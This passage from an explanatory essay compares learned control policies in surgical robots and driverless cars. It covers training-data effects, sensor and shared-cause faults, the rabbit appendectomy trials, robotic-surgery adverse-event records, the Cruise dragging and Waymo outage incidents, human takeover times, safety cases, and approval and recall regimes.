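Surgical policies have similar gaps, which their designers have so far filled with people or extra structure. Mazza and colleagues' policy sees only the current pair of images, so it needs the surgeon's instrument in view to determine what to do next. A surgeon who withdrew the instrument to clean it but still wanted the bowel held would be in much the same position as the hidden officer.

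### Physical variation, social rules and training data

The two fields face different kinds of variation, though this may not fully explain their problems. Tissue varies physically, within bounds set by anatomy. A gallbladder may have a branching artery, for example. Traffic also varies physically, but it involves laws, gestures, conventions that can change quickly, and people who change their behaviour in response to the car.

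This difference doesn't explain why surgical policies are unreliable on some tissue within the bounds. Chen and colleagues' needle policy fell from 17 successes to one with no social rule involved, and removing a cloth was enough to disrupt Wang and colleagues' policy. Training data explain these results better. When Chen and colleagues changed only the data, keeping the robot, network and task the same, success on pig tissue rose from 1 in 20 to 10 in 20. Kim and colleagues trained their policy on thousands of demonstrations with real organs, and it succeeded on all eight test organs. Yee and colleagues trained theirs on recordings from live rabbits, and it finished three of four operations on live rabbits. For surgery, it is reasonably clear that policies do better on tissue like that in their training data, although Kim's and Yee's systems differ from the needle policy in too many other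 ways to count as controlled comparisons, and the bowel policy did well on pig tissue without training on any.

The cause is less clear for cars. By late 2025 Waymo's fleet had driven well over 50 million miles in cities full of school buses, so its training data is unlikely to have lacked pictures of them. More plausibly, it lacked particular combinations, such as a bus seen from a driveway at an angle that hides the stop arm. The cause would then again be the data, but at a finer level of detail. The 19 cases in Austin make it less likely that bad viewing angles explain every case, though they don't rule it out.

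Engineers could separate these explanations by parking a school bus on a test track and driving the car toward it from several directions, with the bus's lights and stop arm on in half the runs. Errors only at awkward angles would suggest a problem with perception or combinations missing from the data. Errors when the bus was in full view would mean that the car had the information and applied the wrong rule. Neither explanation is sufficient for the hidden officer, because the car lacked a record of something it had already seen.

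The difference between anatomy and traffic matters more for testing. Surgeons have catalogued the common variants of the duct and artery, so a team can test a policy on each variant and report the results separately. Nobody can draw up a comparable list of everything a police officer, a road worker or a bus driver might signal. But testing the surgical variants still requires organs that have them. If one in ten is abnormal, a team that takes organs as they come will need about 200 to get 20 abnormal ones. At the exclusion rate Hansen and colleagues report, they would have excluded only about four organs while collecting their 34.

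## Equipment failure and the fallback to a safe state

A policy that copes with every variant of the duct and artery can still injure a patient if a cable works loose or a sensor drifts. Trials on working equipment provide little evidence about such faults, so engineers also have to test what the policy does when part of the machine fails. They must also give the machine a safe state, a condition of acceptably low risk that it can enter after a fault. For a car, this is usually a stop off the roadway. A surgical robot in the middle of a step may have no safe state it can reach on its own, so it depends on a person to take over.

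### How a fault reaches a learned policy

A policy receives numbers from its sensors and sends numbers to its motors, and it has no other information about the hardware. A fault can affect it only by changing its sensor readings or the effects of its commands.

| Fault | What the policy receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor stops | No reading, or the last one repeated | A camera freezes |
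| A sensor drifts | A believable but wrong reading | A radar overstates every distance |
| An actuator weakens | Correct readings that don't match the commands | A worn cable closes the jaws only part of the way |
| Timing slips | Correct readings from different moments | The depth reading lags behind the image |
| Power fails | Several of these faults at once | A blown fuse cuts off two cameras and a motor |
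| Communications fail | Late instructions, or none | A car waits for an answer from remote staff |

A sensor that stops sending readings is usually easy to handle. If a radar sends 20 readings a second, software can notice after three missing ones, or 0.15 seconds, and slow the car. Suppose instead that the radar keeps sending readings but overstates every distance by 10 metres. In the earlier freeway example, with both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, the safe gap was 55.1 metres. The car would now follow at 45.1 metres while its readings showed 55.1, and no alarm would sound. If the car ahead braked at the assumed 8 m/s², the following car could hit it at about 36 km/h. A sensor that stops sending readings can be just as misleading if the software replaces the missing readings with the last one it received.

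A second radar would reveal a disagreement without showing which of the two was wrong, and a third would allow a majority vote. But a learned policy that receives all three readings doesn't necessarily follow the majority. If the sensors always agreed in its training data, training didn't determine which one it should follow when they disagree.

Training data often contain few faults because engineers remove them. Yee and colleagues dropped 135 of their 1,003 recordings of surgery on live rabbits, some because they weren't part of the operation and others because the sensor data had gaps or arrived too slowly. Dropping these recordings makes sense when the aim is to copy a surgeon accurately, but it leaves the policy with few examples of faulty input. Engineers can add artificial faults to the data, but only the kinds they have thought of.

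### Pairs of faults and shared causes

Faults can also occur together. A list of 30 single faults gives 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Testing each pair in 200 situations takes 87,000 tests, which at ten minutes each is about 20 months of continuous running. Testing groups of three would take more than 15 years. The earlier shortcut, in which a few tests cover every pair of conditions, doesn't help much here, because each test would switch on about half the faults at once and the machine would stop working.

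In ordinary software, an engineer can often skip testing a pair of signals together because no part of the program uses both. Skipping a test is harder to justify for a neural network, where nearly every input can affect every output.

The usual protection against single faults is a second channel, such as a spare sensor or a duplicate brake circuit. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours, like the two driving programs in the earlier example, so that independent failures would coincide only once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply, a flooded connector or the same faulty software update. The joint rate is then

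0.05 × 1/10,000 + (0.95 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1/200,000 per hour

This is about 500 times the independent rate, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, or 160,000 hours at 25 mph. With these invented failure rates, a fleet of that size would lose both channels in some car every nine days, instead of once in 12 years if the channels were independent. If the 5% share stayed the same, making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce the joint rate tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent channels.

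Faults that nobody notices also weaken a backup. If one channel can fail undetected and technicians inspect the car every 100 hours, the second channel has up to 100 hours to fail too. Even without a shared cause, the rate at which both channels fail rises from one in 100 million hours to about one in a million. This is another reason to prefer a sensor that stops sending readings when it fails over one that keeps sending believable but wrong ones.

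Using different kinds of sensors removes some shared causes of failure. For example, glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radar. But both still stop if they share a power supply and it fails, and both can become useless if a single faulty program combines their readings.

### The rabbit appendectomies

Yee and colleagues encountered a timing fault while collecting data for their appendectomy policy. Sensors attached to the shaft of each hand-held instrument measured its angle and its depth in the body. In the first version of the device, which they used on rabbit cadavers, angle readings arrived about 25 milliseconds late and depth readings 349 milliseconds late, mostly because the device's software smoothed them. Each recorded position therefore combined a recent angle with a depth measured about 324 milliseconds earlier, in which time an instrument advancing at 20 millimetres per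 second travels about 6.5 millimetres.

To measure the delays, the team moved an instrument with a robot arm whose position they knew, then shifted each stream of readings back by its own delay. They also trained the same policy on corrected and uncorrected recordings and ran each version 16 times in a simulator. The policy lifted the appendix in 81% of runs with the correction and 19% without it. But the error on held-out recordings was lower without the correction, at 0.138 against 0.148. Those recordings presumably contained the same delays, so a policy that reproduced the delays scored well. A team that looked only at this error would have picked the version that usually failed. A test for broken parts wouldn't have found the problem either, because nothing had broken.

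For the live operations, Yee and colleagues built a faster version of the device and retrained the policy on the 849 demonstrations from live rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. The policy then operated on four other live rabbits in one day. In each animal, a surgeon placed the instruments, compared the starting position with the recordings and handed over control. The surgeon also pressed a key to select each phase and could take back control at any time.

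| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the cutting current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Starting measurements within the recorded range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not given |
| Largest deviation at an entry port | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | Not given |

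In the three completed operations, the surgeon didn't touch the instruments between the hand-over and the final cut. The deviations at the entry port were far below the 5-millimetre limit at which the system would have stopped. Readings exceeded that limit that day only while a person was steering the robot. All four animals survived the following week, and the team detected no gross abnormality.

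The fourth operation failed at the hand-over, when the governor that enforces the joint limits stopped the robot, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. A robot arm can often hold its tip in the same place with several arrangements of its joints, and the left arm had started in a poor one. The policy's inputs describe the instrument's roll, tilt and depth but not the arm's joints, so the policy could not detect the problem. The check of the starting position appears to have used the same measurements, which would explain why it didn't prevent the stop.

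Yee and colleagues attribute this failure to the controller, not the policy. That is a fair judgement of the policy, but a patient depends on the whole system, which completed three of four operations. With so few animals, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

The policy could switch on the cutting current only if its output exceeded a threshold, it requested current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock permitted the current. The jaws were closed in all 108 measurements taken with the current on.

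Requiring two requests in a row removes isolated errors. The policy's rate of false requests on held-out recordings was 1.9%. If this were the chance of a false request at each step, and the errors were independent, two in a row would happen about once every 2,800 steps, or every five minutes at ten steps a second. But a policy that has mistaken one structure for another is likely to repeat its request, and only the person at the interlock can catch that mistake, because none of the automatic conditions identifies the tissue between the jaws.

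The phase-recognition program always produced an answer, so its errors could pass for valid output. In the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon 24.6% of the time, no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four phases. In an earlier test on a cadaver, it had jumped to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds and couldn't correct itself because it could only move forward through the phases. The surgeon's key replaced only the program's phase estimate, so the policy still received its estimates of how much of the phase was complete and how long remained until the next one. Three operations succeeded anyway, so either these timing estimates were more accurate than its phase estimates or the policy didn't depend on them much.

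### Malfunctions of surgical robots in hospitals

Three successful operations are too few to show how often a surgical robot's parts fail. Regulators have larger records from hospitals, where surgeons control the robots themselves. These records therefore cover hardware and conventional software, but a learned policy would run on similar machines.

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used a text-analysis program to examine reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, still treats their analysis as the most comprehensive. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 10,624 reports, including 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, over an estimated 1.75 million procedures. That is about one reported malfunction per 217 procedures. From 2007 onwards, reports of injury or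 death averaged 83.4 per 100,000 procedures. The rate of reported adverse events was about twice as high in fields such as heart surgery and head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots most.

Pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, unintended activation of an instrument for 8.6%, system or software errors for 5.0% and imaging problems for 2.6%. The five conditions on the rabbit robot's cutting current would do little to prevent arcing, because they control when the current is on, not where it goes. A surgeon might see the spark or a missing piece of metal, but an imitation policy would probably not respond to either unless its demonstrations included them.

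These totals are a rough guide to the true rates. A report doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm, and many faults go unreported. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, a study of 295 operations with a different robot, recorded malfunctions in 3.4% of cases, most involving the console, monitor or camera. The difference between robots may explain part of the sevenfold gap, but hospitals are also more likely to record a frozen monitor in a study than to report it to a regulator.

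Newer analyses cover robots for joint replacement. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) examined 521 FDA reports from 2017 to 2021. The reports described 546 separate events, of which 304 (56%) were hardware failures during the operation.

*Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, from September 2026, compares four systems using 139 reports to the Australian regulator. Of these, 35 concerned problems with how people used the robot, 10 calibration failures, seven software failures and six protective features that didn't work. Five of those six were on the same system. Calibration failures are particularly relevant to a learned policy because a badly calibrated robot can report a precise position that is wrong. The paper doesn't give a rate per operation, because the reports don't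 show how many operations went well.

### A car that moved after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her forward. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

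| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff receive video and sound while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
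| 8.8 s | The car stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The engineers who investigated the crash for Cruise found no hardware or software failure, but the fallback itself added to the pedestrian's injuries. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on the type of impact. The pedestrian was so close to the bumper that much of her was hidden from the car's laser scanners, and the software wrongly selected pulling over. Cruise also acknowledged a mapping error. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them as part of a person.

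After a fault, a driverless car tries to reach a stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects to the name because the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over also requires the car to know what is around it, and that knowledge is least reliable after a collision.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact. They would have needed more time to understand the video, but even half a minute stopped in a traffic lane seems acceptable when someone may be under the wheels. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged designers to get cars moving again quickly. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that with the update, the car would have stayed stopped.

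### A queue for remote help

Two years later, also in San Francisco, cars failed in the opposite way by staying still for too long. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in place.

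Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and the car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. Staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the remaining cases, at most about 60. Waymo cautions that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. The first signals failed at around noon, but requests didn't clearly exceed normal levels until about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

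Waymo said at a city hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026), or about 36 for each person on duty.

Seventy remote helpers can be plenty for 2,500 cars on an ordinary day. If each car independently needs help 1% of the time, 25 helpers are busy on average, and the number will almost never reach 70. If a power cut raises the rate to 10% for the 829 cars in one area, those cars alone need about 83 helpers. The 1% and 10% are invented, but they illustrate how a shared cause can overwhelm remote help, just as it can disable two sensors at once.

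The accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the staff. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact, whereas Waymo told the regulator only about slow responses. The five-hour gap before the trouble began could be explained by a growing queue or by mobile masts running down their backup batteries. In either case, the power cut affected both the traffic lights and the cars' fallback. It also affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company began calling some cars back at about 3 pm.

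Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as without power, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but partly by removing a human check. The check may have added little, given how many dark signals the cars crossed without trouble, but it could matter more after an earthquake, which could damage the roads as well as the signals. Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

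More remote staff wouldn't necessarily clear a jam, either. Some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS points out that staff who deal with each car separately may not be able to free them in the right order.

A traffic jam can also cause a power fault. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A low battery is normally one of the easiest faults to manage because the car has plenty of warning, but the usual response, driving to a charger, requires a clear road.

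### Whether a person can take over in time

Each fallback depends on something that the original fault may also have damaged.

| Fallback | What it depends on | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Brakes, and a place where a stopped car does little harm | Waymo cars blocked intersections |
| Pull over | A correct picture of the surroundings, and free space | The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian |
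| Ask remote staff | A working link, free staff and time to wait | Staff reached the Cruise car too late, and Waymo's staff fell behind |
| Surgeon takes control of the robot | A working robot, a clear view and an attentive surgeon | Available throughout the three completed rabbit operations, but not needed |
| Team continues without the robot | Instruments that let go of the tissue, and people who can operate without a robot | Worked in the fourth rabbit |

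Surgical teams regularly use the last fallback, which is to continue without the robot. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that the surgeon converted to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of the adverse events that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed, which would be about 780 operations. The team restarted the robot in 3.1% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. Converting may mean continuing with hand-held instruments through the same small incisions, or opening the patient up. It is slower than taking over at the console, but it still works when the robot is broken. An empty car on the road has no close equivalent. Waymo's remote staff give advice without taking control, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains, so someone else has to travel to the car.

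How quickly a person can take over depends on what they were doing beforehand. In a driving-simulator study published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers occupied with another task were generally slower. People react faster in emergencies, but not always well. Researchers don't appear to have published comparable measurements for surgeons supervising a learned policy.

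The controller in the rabbit operations allowed the instruments to move at up to 50 millimetres per second, so a runaway instrument could travel 100 millimetres before a surgeon with a two-second reaction time stopped it. Keeping that distance to 5 millimetres would require a limit of 2.5 millimetres per second, far below the 110 millimetres per second that the surgeon's own movements reached in the live demonstrations. A supervisor can therefore catch a mistake that develops slowly, such as an instrument approaching the wrong tube, but sudden movements require an automatic guard, such as a safety filter or a joint-limit governor. The cutting current is an intermediate case, since it was on for 3 to 4.6 seconds in each rabbit and a two-second reaction would have come when the cut was roughly half done.

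These figures assume that the supervisor is watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Koopman is probably right that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because a person in the car would have felt the impact. But the Tempe crash shows that having a safety driver isn't enough when nothing warns the driver of the danger.

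Supervisors find it harder to stay attentive as the machine improves. If a surgeon had to intervene in one of every 1,000 operations performed by a surgical policy, a surgeon who supervised 200 a year would intervene about once every five years and would have little recent practice. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon had to follow the procedure closely enough to press a key at each new phase, which probably helped the surgeon stay attentive. A reliable phase predictor would make the key unnecessary, and the surgeon would have less reason to keep watching.

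## How surgical robots and driverless cars are approved and corrected

Someone has to decide whether a machine is safe enough to use, even though its sensors can drift and its supervisor can stop paying attention. No proof, trial record or simulation is enough to decide this alone, so companies combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Surgical robots and driverless cars differ in who examines the safety case and whether anyone outside the company must do so before the machine goes into service.

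### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this robot clips a duct as safely as a surgeon does". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until a test result, a proof or an inspection record can support each of them, and they record their assumptions. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram a safety case. The notation includes a symbol for an argument that nobody has developed yet, which is useful because a missing argument is easy to overlook among thousands of pages of test reports. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a company must show how each report supports the claim, as well as collect the reports.

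*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards for cars. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. ISO 21448 adds harm from a system that works as designed but has limited sensors or an incomplete specification. UL 4600 covers the autonomous vehicle as a whole and also counts damage to property and injury to animals as losses.

Under ISO 26262, engineers usually reduce the risk from each hazard separately, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks that remain. If a car has 500 hazards and each causes one death per 10 billion miles, together they cause five deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the rate for human drivers. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks, but it defines a safe system as one whose risk is acceptable according to its own safety case, so the company that writes the case also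 decides how much risk is acceptable.

Doubts about the sub-claims add up too, so a long argument can be weak even if every step looks convincing. If a case needs five sub-claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77% if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they aren't.

### A clip and a taxi

The top-level claim in a hypothetical safety case for a surgical policy might be that, once a surgeon has exposed the gallbladder's duct and artery in an adult having a planned gallbladder removal, the policy clips the duct at least as safely as a surgeon would.

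| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The policy starts only in suitable patients | A checklist and a camera check before the hand-over | The surgeon recognises unusual anatomy |
| The clip goes on the right tube (weakest link) | Trials on each anatomical variant, first on organs, then in patients | Living tissue is enough like the tissue in the trials |
| The clip closes fully and holds | Bench tests under pressure | The duct isn't unusually thick or inflamed |
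| The instrument stays out of forbidden regions | A proof for the safety filter | Position readings and force limits are correct |
| The surgeon can stop a bad movement in time | Timed takeovers at the permitted speed | The surgeon is watching |

The second sub-claim is the weakest because the best evidence for it comes from eight pig gallbladders outside the body. A team could strengthen it by having the surgeon confirm that it is the right tube before the clip closes, but the claim would then depend more on the surgeon, who can misidentify it too. Limiting the first version to clipping, without cutting, would make mistakes easier to reverse, because a surgeon who notices a misplaced clip can often remove it but cannot undo a cut.

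The top claim for driverless taxis might be that, on the mapped surface streets of one city and in permitted weather, they injure fewer people than human drivers would and don't increase the risk to any group of road users.

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The cars avoid crashes in ordinary traffic | Rider-only miles, simulated conflicts | New software drives like the old |
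| The cars obey temporary rules, such as cones and hand signals (weakest link) | Track tests, generated scenes, records of past errors | The tests cover the ways in which people close roads and direct traffic |
| The cars stay within their limits on weather and place | Maps, forecasts, sensor tests | Maps and forecasts are up to date |
| After a fault, the cars stop where they do little harm | Artificial faults, drills with remote staff | One fault doesn't affect too many cars at once |
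| The company finds and corrects new hazards quickly | Monitoring and incident reports | Someone notices errors that hurt nobody |

Here the first sub-claim has more evidence than almost anything else in the field. Very little of that evidence applies to the second, because only a small share of the miles driven include a closed lane or an officer in the road. Waymo's cars also kept entering closed lanes after the company had twice changed their limits or software.

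### Approval of a surgical robot

In the United States, a company first writes a short statement of its device's intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who operates it. "Clips the gallbladder's duct under a surgeon's supervision" and "removes gallbladders" are different intended uses, even if the robot and the network are identical. The statement works much like a narrow operational design domain (ODD), and the FDA judges whether the evidence supports that use.

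The company then tests the device on the bench and usually in animals. If a study in people would carry significant risk, the company needs an ethics committee's approval and the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption, before it can begin. Patients must give informed consent. The first study of a new kind of device often includes only a few patients, and a larger one follows if they do well.

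A company can seek clearance to sell the device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A policy that places clips by itself would probably not qualify, because existing robots for soft tissue move only under a surgeon's control. It would more likely need either the De Novo route, which is for new devices of low or moderate risk, or premarket approval, the most demanding route. In the European Union, the company takes its evidence to a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products before they go on sale.

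Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, generally within 30 days in the United States. The EU normally allows 15 days for a serious incident and less for a death. Regulators then look for patterns in these reports.

### Software that changes after approval

Retraining a network can change all its weights in an afternoon. In the United States, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which could apply to almost any retraining of a policy that controls how a robot handles tissue. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test each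 one, and assesses their risks. If a change stays within the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without a new application.

A plan for the clip policy might permit retraining for a new model of endoscope. The protocol could require 299 successful trials in a row on new organs, which would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The plan would not permit the policy to start cutting, because that is a new use. The company would also need new organs, or at least new recordings, for each update, because results on a reused test set gradually become too favourable if engineers keep choosing the version that does best on it.

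The EU's medical-device rules, as adopted in 2017, have no direct equivalent, and a notified body has to assess significant changes to the devices it has certified. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

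These plans suit a policy that engineers retrain and then freeze again. A policy that learns from each operation is harder to regulate because no fixed version exists to test. Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues address this problem in a 2026 article in *Frontiers in Science*. According to the publisher's announcement, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026), they want regulators to adapt licensing routes, device classes, compliance standards and post-approval monitoring to the higher risk of systems that change. They also want clinical trials to use standard measures of how the software performs and how people work with it. Surgeons, in their view, should remain the chief decision-makers.

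Standard measures may be the most useful of these proposals. A regulator can't easily compare studies of surgical policies when one reports completed tasks, another reports steps done right at the first attempt, and a third excludes organs with unusual anatomy. Continual learning looks less urgent. The surgical policies that have worked on tissue so far were frozen during their trials, and a manufacturer can collect data from every operation without letting the policy change itself.

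### Self-certification, permits and recalls

No federal agency in the United States approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. Koopman and Widen call these standards necessary but not sufficient, because they mostly test conventional vehicle features. A company can add a driving computer to a certified car and meet every standard without showing any federal official how the computer drives.

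Some older rules unintentionally block driverless vehicles. Federal rules require a truck driver to put warning signs on the road around a broken-down truck, which in effect requires a person on board. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the trucking company Aurora obtained a waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Regulators must renew the waiver every three months, and Aurora must collect data on whether the beacons work.

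States fill part of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and the state's utilities commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. Other states have generally required less.

Federal regulators act mainly after something goes wrong. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and require a recall. A company that itself identifies a safety defect has five working days to notify the agency. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA treats a defect as a specific problem that it can connect to a pattern of harmful events, and has not historically considered whether the vehicle is safer overall than a human driver. A fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do can therefore still have a defect. Koopman and Widen cite the recall of a driving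 system that its designers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

Congress has considered changing this system. The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles, but would need a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a human-driven truck. The case would cover the system's ODD, hazards, cybersecurity, and abilities such as recognising school buses. Marc Scribner, a policy analyst at the Reason Foundation, told Reason that he prefers this to a fixed performance test because nobody yet agrees on what the test should be.

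A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Despite the article's title, this was not a vote of the whole House. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal in July.

A second bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would apply to cars more broadly and require federal standards by September 2027. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it by 12 votes to 11, though the small number of votes suggests it was a subcommittee. Neither bill appears to have become law by late 2026.

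The SELF DRIVE Act could also weaken the states' role. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* reports that the bill, as introduced in February, would forbid states to "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems. If courts read those words broadly, California might lose the power to ban a company from its freeways, which it used against Waymo in November.

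### Approval before sale

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted twice on the same requirements because two overlapping treaties govern vehicle rules. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. The United States voted for the rules, but its manufacturers will keep certifying their own cars unless American law changes.

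Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in early December. In a treaty notice, the United Nations (2026) said it received the draft on 28 July and that a six-month period for objections would follow. The regulation can therefore take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, which rules out the estimate of about one month in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

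Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their vehicles in service. A representative of Japan, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the January draft sets no single performance figure. Much will therefore depend on how demanding each approval authority is. A manufacturer could take its case to the most lenient authority and then sell everywhere. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that guidance to make authorities apply the rules consistently went to the forum in November, presumably in part to prevent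 this.

The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but it is harder to measure because nobody records the mileage of careful drivers separately. Companies will probably test compliance one scenario at a time, against a computer model of an attentive driver.

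The EU already had rules for approving fully automated vehicles before sale, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As first published, it suggested one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible target. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, well under half the American death rate. A company would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show on the road that it meets this target, so before its first sale it has to rely on simulation, tests and argument.

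The UN rules may not be finished either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA submitted a list of potential chapters to the UN working group in October, including work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, all areas where American robotaxis have had trouble.

### Release in stages

A driverless car company makes most of the decisions between getting its first permit and running a fleet of thousands. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the 12 criteria Waymo reviews when deciding whether to release a new version of its software. Some concern driving, such as predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have completed their hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs.

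Specialists report on each criterion, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board doesn't combine the results into one number, because Waymo has no reliable way to add up such different risks. A single event can still block a release, which Favarò and colleagues say has happened. The company sets its targets before each review but doesn't publish them in the paper. People independent of the reviewed work write Waymo's safety case, and another independent reviewer checks it, but all of them are inside the company. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build such a case.

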